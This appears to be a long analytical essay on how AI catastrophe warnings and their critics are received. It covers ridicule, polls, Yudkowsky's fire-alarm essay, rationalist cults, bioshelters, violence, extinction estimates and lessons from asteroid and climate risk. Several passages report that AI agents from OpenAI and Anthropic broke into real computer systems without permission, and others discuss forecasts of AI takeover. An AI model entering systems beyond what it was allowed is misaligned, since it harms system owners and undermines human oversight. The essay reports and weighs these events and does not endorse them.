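The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than Marcus and call the evidence for doomers' scenarios "nonexistent". In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommend an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The phrase is debatable, but both companies reported that their models had entered real systems without permission. The incidents are evidence that AI agents sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but they fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

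### Is it a sales pitch?

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. He jokes that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote. Bender and Hanna similarly call doomers and AI's promoters two sides of the same coin, because both assume that immensely powerful AI is coming.

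Serazio may be right about the warnings' effect, but a sales motive can't explain where they came from. Good was writing about uncontrollable machines half a century before OpenAI existed. Coxon gave up shares, and Hubinger said his employer had no plan, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Marcus claims that venture capitalists put in billions more every time doomers raise the alarm. Investment did grow as the warnings grew louder, but so did AI's abilities and sales, and he doesn't separate these causes.

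Some people doubt that those who warn about AI catastrophe are sincere, because the warners sound calm. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Wennerberg (2026) thought Hubinger had mentioned human extinction as if it were a fun fact. Wennerberg said he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed the chance was that high. He found protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates more believable, but a little mad. Warners thus seem insincere if they stay calm and unstable if they panic. The students in the smoke-filled room made a similar mistake when they took other people's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

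Regulatory capture is a more specific charge than salesmanship. Strict rules could protect today's leading companies by making it too expensive for newcomers to catch up, and an exemption from competition law could let those companies divide the market. Sacks had good reason to object to the exemption. But his alternative, relying on lawsuits, has a serious gap, because lawsuits come after the harm and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, draws a better conclusion from the companies' conflict of interest. He thinks AI needs regulation but the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all a company that is winning the race.

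### Is it religion in new dress?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares predictions of AI doom with millenarian prophecy, the belief that a cataclysm will lead to a perfect world. He identifies six stages: a corrupt present, prophecy, tribulation, a threat to human survival, rescue, and utopia. In his comparison, the superintelligence corresponds to the Antichrist, and the researchers who might align it correspond to the saviour. He concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

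The comparison may explain why the story appeals to people, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. Thelot's description of the stages includes an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out at the last second how to divert it. Asteroids are real, and the warnings about them deserved a place in policy. The stages also fit AI optimists better than pessimists, because the prophecy in his version is that technology will free people from their bodies, and many pessimists expect no paradise at all. A critic could still cite the long record of failed predictions, but that argument depends on how often similar warnings come true, not on whether they follow the same stages.

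### Does it distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, has said that talk of doom is "meant to distract us". She and other critics fear it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern in every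 group.

This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. But the experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines. The warnings could still crowd out other work in legislatures, which have limited time, and in foundations, which have limited money. To test that, researchers would have to follow hearings and grants over several years.

### What the public thinks

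Polls show that the public is far less scornful of the warnings than the history of elite jokes would suggest. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future and 22% disagreed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, found that 59% agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43% were concerned that AI might end the human race.

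However, when Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and many people probably hadn't thought about the question before. Another poll, which Curi cited in October 2026, found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society, but people can think that because they worry about jobs or data centres, without fearing extinction.

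The polls also don't show what people think of those who warn about AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which participants read the same AI warning attributed to either a "doomer" or an engineer. Without one, we can't tell whether the "doomer" label makes people less likely to believe the warning, or by how much.

### From cranks to cartels

Most of the criticism is ordinary disagreement. Marcus wants a mechanism, Newsom wanted a different kind of law, and Sacks prefers lawsuits to licences. Each could in principle change his mind given better evidence or a better proposal.

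Some of the treatment of Amodei fits Link and Phelan's definition of stigma. The memo labelled him, linked the label to a stereotype of people who care more about shrimp than families, and set such people apart from ordinary Americans. Its readers had the power to exclude him. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials advised against it. One of them told Curi and Caputo this was because "Dario's a little too weird". That is unusually direct evidence that someone warning about AI was denied a hearing because he seemed odd, though it comes from a single unnamed official and the White House also disliked Anthropic's politics. The exclusion didn't last, since Amodei was at the White House by the end of September.

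Ridicule is sometimes a deliberate tactic too. Bender and colleagues describe their podcast as applying "ridicule as praxis" to ideas such as human-level AI. By Link and Phelan's definition, the three of them can't stigmatise the head of a company preparing one of the largest share sales in history, but they could do more harm to a student or junior researcher who gives the same warning about AI.

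High status has brought people who warn about AI catastrophe attention but not trust. Rees could place Vinge and Kurzweil on the fringe, but the people who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clearly not on it, so critics now ask what they stand to gain. Boyer and Parren's experiments suggested that an employee who admits a product's flaw might seem especially credible. Coxon had that advantage and very little money at stake, yet critics quickly found other reasons to suspect him. It is also hard to know how much of the larger audience is due to status, because AI became far more capable over the same years. Some machines have now broken into computers, which makes warnings about that danger sound less like science fiction.

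## How do ridicule and expected catastrophe change AI safety communities?

People who expect an AI catastrophe may behave unusually because others ridicule them or because they expect the catastrophe. One way to separate these causes is to ask whether they would act the same way if everyone respected their opinion. A researcher who softens an opinion to avoid looking foolish would probably stop doing so, but someone who no longer saves for old age because they expect the world to end still wouldn't save.

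### Waiting for the alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about how embarrassment might delay a response to AI. Artificial general intelligence roughly means AI that can do any mental task a person can. Yudkowsky starts from the smoke-filled room experiment and asks why people who would sit still in smoke walk out when an alarm rings. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so leaving isn't embarrassing.

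Yudkowsky predicted that people could explain away any sign of AGI short of AGI itself. He pointed out that even inventors often don't see their own breakthroughs coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

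Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense that requires working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score then was between 50% and 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%, still below the researcher's limit. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence was not based on a real model of progress.

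He also offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same odds as they do and approved of acting on them. If acting then feels much easier, he says, their hesitation was never about the odds. The test is flawed because universal agreement would be some evidence that the odds were right. A person could reasonably feel more confident in the imagined world even if fear of ridicule wasn't holding them back in this one.

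### Do people need an alarm?

In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In 1979 a fire in a Manchester department store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks that when people do obey an alarm, it is often because someone in authority requires it, the noise is unbearable, or they were asleep and had not noticed the fire. An alarm also gives cautious people a reason to leave besides their own fear.

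One view is that concern usually spreads without a single decisive moment. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering before most of their colleagues did. Once one person speaks up, the next finds it less embarrassing to do so, and the group gradually becomes more worried or finds a reason to relax.

Grace only partly accepts that shame about fear explains the smoke experiment. The students who stayed said they had not thought there was a fire, and did not mention being afraid of looking foolish. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too. Fear of looking foolish can't easily explain this, because the others could not see what they did. Grace also finds it hard to do things in public that have nothing to do with fear, such as wearing a cape.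 She suspects that people mostly dislike standing out, and that looking frightened is just one way to do that.

A reader who replied to *Beyond Fire Alarms* agreed that such alarms are rare but thought their rarity was the problem, since establishing common knowledge takes a lot of resources, which nobody has committed. Grace would like people to build some alarms, and suggests agreeing on measurable thresholds before anyone has a reason to dispute them. She also suggests appointing the equivalent of fire wardens, who could order a company to set a project aside.

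Events since 2017 support parts of both essays. Concern about AI spread gradually, as Grace expected. In September 2026 the largest AI companies endorsed slower development, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined the heads of major AI research groups still writing articles against alarmism just before AGI arrived. But he was right that no sign would settle the argument. He pictured sceptics near the end still pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and AI agents have broken into real computer systems, yet David Sacks called the reaction a panic.

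### Respectable understatement and blunt warning

If concern spreads through conversation, it matters whether people say what they think. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe described politicians, investors and members of the AI safety community who wanted progress towards AGI to stop but thought that was infeasible. These people publicly asked for less because they feared that voicing an extreme opinion would make them less credible when arguing for proposals that might pass. Leahy and Gabe consider this deceptive even if no single statement is false.

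Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of an opinion teaches them to treat it as shameful. He recommends presenting the danger as obvious and serious. But listeners who have never heard the argument may not find the danger obvious, and may conclude that he is overconfident.

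Dario Amodei has argued for restraint in how people talk about AI. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he said he wanted to avoid the tone of science fiction because it makes people take the subject less seriously. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, and that their quasi-religious language helped cause a backlash.

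The evidence doesn't clearly favour either blunt or restrained warnings. The White House took the 2023 extinction statement more seriously than Yudkowsky's starker prediction, but the statement's signatories may have mattered more than its tone. Yudkowsky and Soares's blunt book became a bestseller in 2025. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience but also brought attacks on his character. Restrained speakers have been attacked too. Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering in October 2025, although Amodei had been choosing his words carefully for years.

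Soares relies largely on his own conversations, and he has had a lot of practice. Someone could test whether bluntness works for other people by giving similar audiences the same warning in different tones. Even then, a tone that persuades a senator might not persuade a machine learning researcher.

Understating a risk does harm whether or not it persuades people better. Suppose ten researchers each privately put the risk at 20% but say 5% to sound reasonable. A listener who hears all ten will become more confident in the 5% figure, because errors in the same direction don't average out. Each researcher may also take the others' public figures as sincere and start to doubt their own private estimate. A speaker can avoid this by stating their real estimate calmly. Evan Hubinger did so after Coxon resigned, although at least one reader found his calm hard to believe.

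### Climate scientists and "least drama"

Climate science is a useful comparison because researchers can check old predictions against measurements. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists had more often understated the danger than exaggerated it, though sceptics have often accused them of alarmism. They cited studies showing that some key features of global warming had turned out worse than predicted, particularly in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science. Their cases included predictions of ozone loss over the Arctic and of the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

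Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest it comes partly from scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and lack of emotion. A dramatic result seems to violate those norms, so scientists may demand more evidence for it than for a dull one. If this is correct, experts can understate a danger even when nobody mocks them. Accusations of alarmism could strengthen the tendency, but their effect would be hard to measure.

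AI researchers may also be biased toward reticence. In the survey that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2023, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents had expected a year earlier. The earlier respondents may have been too cautious, or ChatGPT may have surprised them. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In an earlier survey that Yudkowsky cites, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, said 121 years. Because the estimates vary this much, they are weak evidence of whether researchers are reticent.

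The comparison with climate scientists is weaker for predictions of extinction, because nobody can check them against measurements. Many people who make such predictions also come from blogs and small institutes where a dramatic conclusion isn't embarrassing and may even win respect. Climate scientists' caution is therefore a poor reason to assume that everyone who warns about AI is understating the danger.

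### The flood that never came

Some critics compare the AI safety community to a doomsday cult and expect its members to believe more strongly when their predictions fail. That expectation comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from aliens. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck.

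No saucers came. According to the book, Martin then announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, and followers who had avoided reporters began to seek them out. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. The followers had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy, so it was easier to explain the failure away than to admit it, and winning converts reassured them.

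*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had announced the prophecy in a magazine, and Martin had clashed with the police over her efforts to convert high school students. In early December the group spent more than an hour instructing a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. *When Prophecy Fails* treats this as part of a quiet period, but presents the hour and a half Martin spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of new zeal.

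The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. Its members believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual role, and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he told Laughead that he was struggling to believe, and Laughead responded with a passionate speech about faith. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens for a follower. Even the brief burst of faith after the failure may therefore have depended on the researchers.

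The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings without defending the prophecy in any of them.

Kelly's evidence of interference is stronger than his evidence about what people privately believed. Newspapers had mocked Martin, and she had fled Chicago under threat of being sent to a mental hospital, so she had good reason to play down the prophecy even if she still believed it. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. The prediction seems to have died out, but all three went on believing in messages from aliens.

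Other studies also give little support to the idea that failed prophecies make believers more zealous. Researchers studying a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s found no increase in recruiting after its prophecy failed, and a Baha'i group studied in the 1980s lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruitment, although the movement survived. The religious scholars J. Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson concluded from wider reviews that many groups survive failed prophecies. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than those that collapsed. He also reports that of five cases Melton used, two groups collapsed immediately, one lost many members, and the fate of another can't be verified.

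Yudkowsky used *When Prophecy Fails* as a source for his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", as a LessWrong discussion of *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* pointed out. The essay argues that a group can become more extreme after a failure because its moderate members leave. If ten members each have a different level of conviction from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5. If the five least convinced leave, the average rises to 8, which an observer could easily mistake for growing faith even though nobody believes more than before.

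Ridicule could have the same effect if it drove away the people who cared most about their reputations. The AI safety community as a whole has instead grown, and has attracted government scientists and company executives. Most of its members also give probabilities over many years rather than naming a day. This makes them unlikely to face a sudden disappointment like Martin's, but it also makes their predictions slower to test.

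### A field outside the universities

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives a better account of how the community works than the cult comparison does. It describes an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and studies four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the paper's example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at an AI company and keeps up with research posted on the community's forums.

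A single AI safety community can influence someone's friends, career and reading. Members disagree in public, but they often learn from the same forums, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe the role of money. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, put a large sum into the field through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year. The field kept growing and now has more varied funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada and others set up institutes or programmes. It also counted about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups.

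The research on the community's culture began at Princeton in spring 2022. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), a Crooked Timber essay from the same project, says the researchers wanted to trace how the field's ideologies move people, money and research "towards a utopic vision of living with AI". That phrase suggests they were sceptical of the movement, but their description of its institutions doesn't depend on that view. The essay also notes that people often describe the field as opposed to AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on harms AI is already causing.

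Stigma may help explain why the field developed outside universities. A young academic who wrote about superintelligence in 2005 could have damaged their career, while anyone could write about it on a blog without approval. But some of the founders had no academic careers to protect and preferred blogs anyway, and private donors let people work without a university. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. One likely loss is criticism from reviewers who don't share the field's assumptions.

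### Groups that went wrong

A few small groups around the rationalist community became cult-like. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, wrote about them in a 2025 article for *Asterisk*, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" At one group, Leverage Research, some members spent long hours examining one another's psychology and came to fear something like demonic influence. Another, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader was accused of abuse.

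Brennan's explanation is mostly about beliefs and living arrangements. If a few people think they may decide the fate of humanity, ordinary limits on work, money or loyalty can look selfish. Isolation makes this worse, because members who live and work together may hear no outside opinions. Rationalists also pride themselves on taking strange arguments seriously, which can make it harder to reject a bad one just because its conclusion is awful.

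Ridicule could contribute to a group's isolation by making outsiders seem hostile, much as forum preppers came to distrust journalists. But a group can also isolate itself without being ridiculed, and a leader who wants control has good reason to encourage isolation. Brennan's cases are few and were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such groups form among rationalists, or whether they are more common there than in religious or political movements.

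### Shelters and pensions

Some people who work on AI risk have changed their private lives. Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a partly different reason. He expected machines to be doing all the work by the time he retired, if people were still alive.

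Only a very high estimate of the risk would financially justify not saving for retirement. A dollar that earns 5% a year above inflation grows to about $4.30 in 30 years. On average, that is worth more than a dollar today unless the chance that money will be useless by then, because everyone is dead or everything is free, exceeds about 77%. A 10% chance of extinction would barely affect the decision. People who stopped saving and turned out to be wrong would also face a poor old age, which is a reason to keep saving even at somewhat higher odds.

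Other AI researchers have built bioshelters, which are sealed rooms or tents that keep out airborne germs by pumping in filtered air. A bioshelter could protect its owner if someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, which might take an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. It presumably wouldn't stop a superintelligence determined to kill everyone. Suppose a bioshelter costs $10,000 and would save its owner in half of such pandemics, and the owner values their life at $10 million. It is worth buying if the chance of such a pandemic is above 0.2%.

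One researcher who was building shelters asked a reporter to use a pseudonym, but this single anecdote isn't evidence of stigma. The researcher may have feared ridicule, an employer's objections, or strangers at the door during a pandemic. American families hid fallout shelters in 1961 to keep strangers away.

Executives have been much more open about their preparations. In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. The disasters he had in mind included an AI attack, a synthetic virus and nuclear war. In 2023 he said none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Mark Zuckerberg has an underground shelter in Hawaii, but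 he calls it a basement and hasn't linked it to AI.

These preparations don't seem to have hurt the executives' status much. Altman's list amused journalists, but he went on to run one of the most valuable companies in the world. A junior researcher who kept gas masks might lose more status, but too few cases have been reported to tell.

### Violence at the edge

The deadliest group with links to the rationalist community is known as the Zizians, after a blogger who calls herself Ziz. Its members had broken with the community's main organisations by 2019, when police arrested Ziz and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat. Authorities and journalists have connected people in or near the group to several killings. In January 2025 someone fatally stabbed a California landlord who was due to testify about an earlier attack by his tenants. Three days later a US Border Patrol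 agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out in Vermont.

Fear of AI doesn't readily explain these deaths. The landlord had been in a dispute with his tenants, and the shoot-out began with a traffic stop. The group also had unusual beliefs about animals, morality and the human brain. Treating the Zizians as the rationalist community's militant wing would be misleading, since members of that community had published warnings about them well before the 2025 killings.

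AI was more central to an incident in November 2025. Stop AI, a small group that blocks the doors of AI companies as a form of civil disobedience, said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group feared that he might attack AI company employees, so it reported him to the police and warned the companies. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, and nobody there was hurt.

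In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who, they said, had written about AI as a threat to humanity. He had posted in the online chat group of PauseAI, which uses lawful protest to campaign for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. It can't vet everyone who joins an open chat group, and posting a few messages there did not make him its representative.

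Some critics blame this kind of violence on blunt warnings. The concern is reasonable, because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could see almost any act as self-defence. But the belief alone must be a weak cause. Polls suggest that more than 100 million American adults worry about AI ending the human race, and hardly any have attacked anyone over it. Ridicule might push an isolated person further from people who could talk them out of violence, but the public evidence in these cases doesn't show that it did.

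Campaigners can still reduce the risk without hiding their beliefs. Stop AI did this when it reported its own founder, even though the report was bound to embarrass a group already easy to mock.

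## Which lessons carry over to AI risk?

The astronomers who asked Congress to pay for an asteroid search admitted that a large impact was very unlikely in anyone's lifetime, but argued that a few million dollars a year was a sensible price for reducing the risk. Many people who warn about AI can't honestly make the same argument, because they think a catastrophe is fairly likely and want governments to slow down one of the world's richest industries, which would cost far more.

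### How likely do people think it is?

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ by a factor of about 200. The lowest in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated such risks for months. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) contains most of the higher ones. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda calling his own estimate "ridiculously high".

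| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Specialists in the same tournament | 3% (median) | The same |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 survey | At least 10%, according to over half | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment |
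| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | 10% to 50% | The destruction of humanity |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | About 50% | "Doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI killing everyone |

The researchers' opinions may have changed less than the table suggests. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The people named aren't a random sample, since worried people have more reason to publish a number. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried.

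The superforecasters' low figure deserves some weight because of their record on other subjects, but they badly underestimated AI's progress. They gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so that July. This doesn't prove that the superforecasters also misjudged the danger, though the speed of progress and the danger are connected.

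Some warnings have become more urgent. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano said AIs could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. But *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks* (Linford, 2026) cites a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague.

Waiting won't settle most of this dispute. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 200 times the superforecasters' rate, which works out at roughly 0.05% a decade. But if an observer began by thinking 10% and 0.05% equally likely to be right, ten years without a catastrophe would only lower the 10% figure's chance of being right from 50% to 47%. If Kokotajlo's 80% also referred to one decade, the same comparison with 0.05% would lower its chance from 50% to 17%.

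### Where the comparison breaks down

Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from craters and orbits, but there is no record of earlier superintelligences, so AI forecasts depend on models and a few measurements. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of the forecasters had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

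An asteroid forecast can change just as quickly, as the one for 2024 YR4 did. But astronomers in any country can check the observations, whereas METR relied on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff.

People who worry about AI also disagree about the remedy, and someone who fully accepts the danger can still think two of these three plans would make it worse. Amodei wants to slow AI development without pausing it, because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Lifland works, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research.

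A household can store water in its cellar without anyone else's cooperation, but slowing AI development requires rivals to cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but each gain by defecting. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

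AI also involves far more money. Astronomers stood to gain telescopes, but Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But some people have a commercial interest in reassuring the public. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, so a listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount LeCun's reassurance too.

The strangest difference is that some of the people warning most loudly about AI are also building it. Alexander shows that Amodei, at least, didn't invent his concern to sell a product. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the record of which runs to 62 pages. This is good evidence that he was sincere then, but it doesn't show that building the technology was wise or that he can judge his own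 company fairly.

### Four older risks

*Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022) compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. A summary with the same title from their institute, GCRI, draws a lesson from each. Biotechnology is both useful and risky, and its scientists have argued for decades about which experiments to allow. The race for the atomic bomb shows what a race for AI might look like. Fossil fuel companies played down global warming, and AI companies could do the same with the risks of AI. Asteroids show that policymakers can learn to take a subject seriously after years of laughing at it.

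Baum and colleagues draw four general lessons. A risk's extreme severity may not be enough to make people act. People's incentives and intellectual habits influence how they see a risk, perhaps most when its size is uncertain. Success often depends on winning the support of people who would lose from the remedy. Wider social and political conditions affect both the risk and the response.

The asteroid budget fits the first lesson well, since it grew fastest after astronomers had found most of the dangerous objects. The third lesson matters most for AI, but the asteroid case is little help with it because no industry lost money when NASA bought telescopes. Biotechnology is a better guide. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species and asked colleagues to do the same. At a conference at Asilomar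 in California the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. But most of them were academics, and the government agency that funded much of their research could enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas AI companies have private investors.

### A scale for AI danger

The Torino scale let astronomers draw attention to the asteroid 2024 YR4 without implying that it would hit Earth, and with no obvious loss of trust. A similar scale for AI could help officials distinguish a worrying test result from an emergency.

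A risk scale is only as reliable as the measurements it is based on. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. Officials never lowered it to either of the two safest colours, and the public could not tell what evidence had prompted a change or what to do about it. Comedians mocked the scale, and the government scrapped it in 2011.

Colour-coding the probability of extinction would repeat that mistake, because the experts' estimates range from under 1% to 80%. An AI scale should instead grade what testers can observe, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a dangerous virus. AI companies have published thresholds of this kind since 2023, but each company writes its own and can revise them. A shared scale would let outsiders compare companies and notice when one had changed its thresholds.

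### Who should judge the warning?

The independent review of the 2009 swine flu response was more persuasive than WHO's own denials, partly because it also criticised WHO. The panel that rejected Iben Browning's earthquake forecast was also independent, but it reported too late to change many minds. These cases support having warnings assessed by people who neither issued them nor campaigned for them.

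People who assess a warning need to be independent of whoever would benefit from reassurance, as well as of whoever raised the alarm. The experts at L'Aquila had no stake in the radon theory, but they were advising an agency that wanted a calm public.

For AI, that rules out relying only on companies, campaigners or a ministry that wants investment. METR's review is progress, but Anthropic invited it and could decline to do so again. Amodei now wants the law to require companies to accept outside evaluators with roughly the access that employees have. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the idea but disagrees with much else in Amodei's essay. Many of the people qualified for this work share friends, funders and forums with the AI safety community, so a good panel would also include security engineers and sceptical academics.

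### Saying what would count against it

The officials behind the 1976 vaccination programme set no condition for stopping it, and Paul Ehrlich could always postpone the famines he predicted to a later decade. Both cases suggest that people who warn of a catastrophe should say in advance what would show they were wrong.

A precise forecast can still be unsound, however. Browning named a date to within a few days, and that probably helped him frighten people in Missouri. And when someone warns that a catastrophe has a 3% chance of happening, one harmless outcome doesn't refute the warning. People who warn about AI risk therefore need to predict events that should come well before a catastrophe.

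Lifland and colleagues have forecast automated researchers in 2027, on the reasonable condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Companies have since announced slowdowns, so if 2028 is uneventful, the forecasters could claim that caution postponed the danger. But the same group has published estimates of how much delay the measures would cause, and Anthropic's steps so far would account for only a few weeks. The forecasters have therefore largely ruled out the excuse that makes the preparedness paradox so hard to argue with.

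### Precautions that are useful anyway

Precautions that are useful even without a catastrophe are easy to defend because their value doesn't depend entirely on anyone's estimate of its probability. Helsinki's residents swim in some of their shelters, and a family can eat its spare tinned food. Asteroid defence also got much of its money when the search for asteroids supported plans to send astronauts to one.

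The AI equivalents include fixing vulnerable software, protecting models from theft, and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. All of these would be worthwhile even without an AI catastrophe, because they also protect against ordinary criminals and natural viruses. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, Sam Altman said development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, Axios reported.

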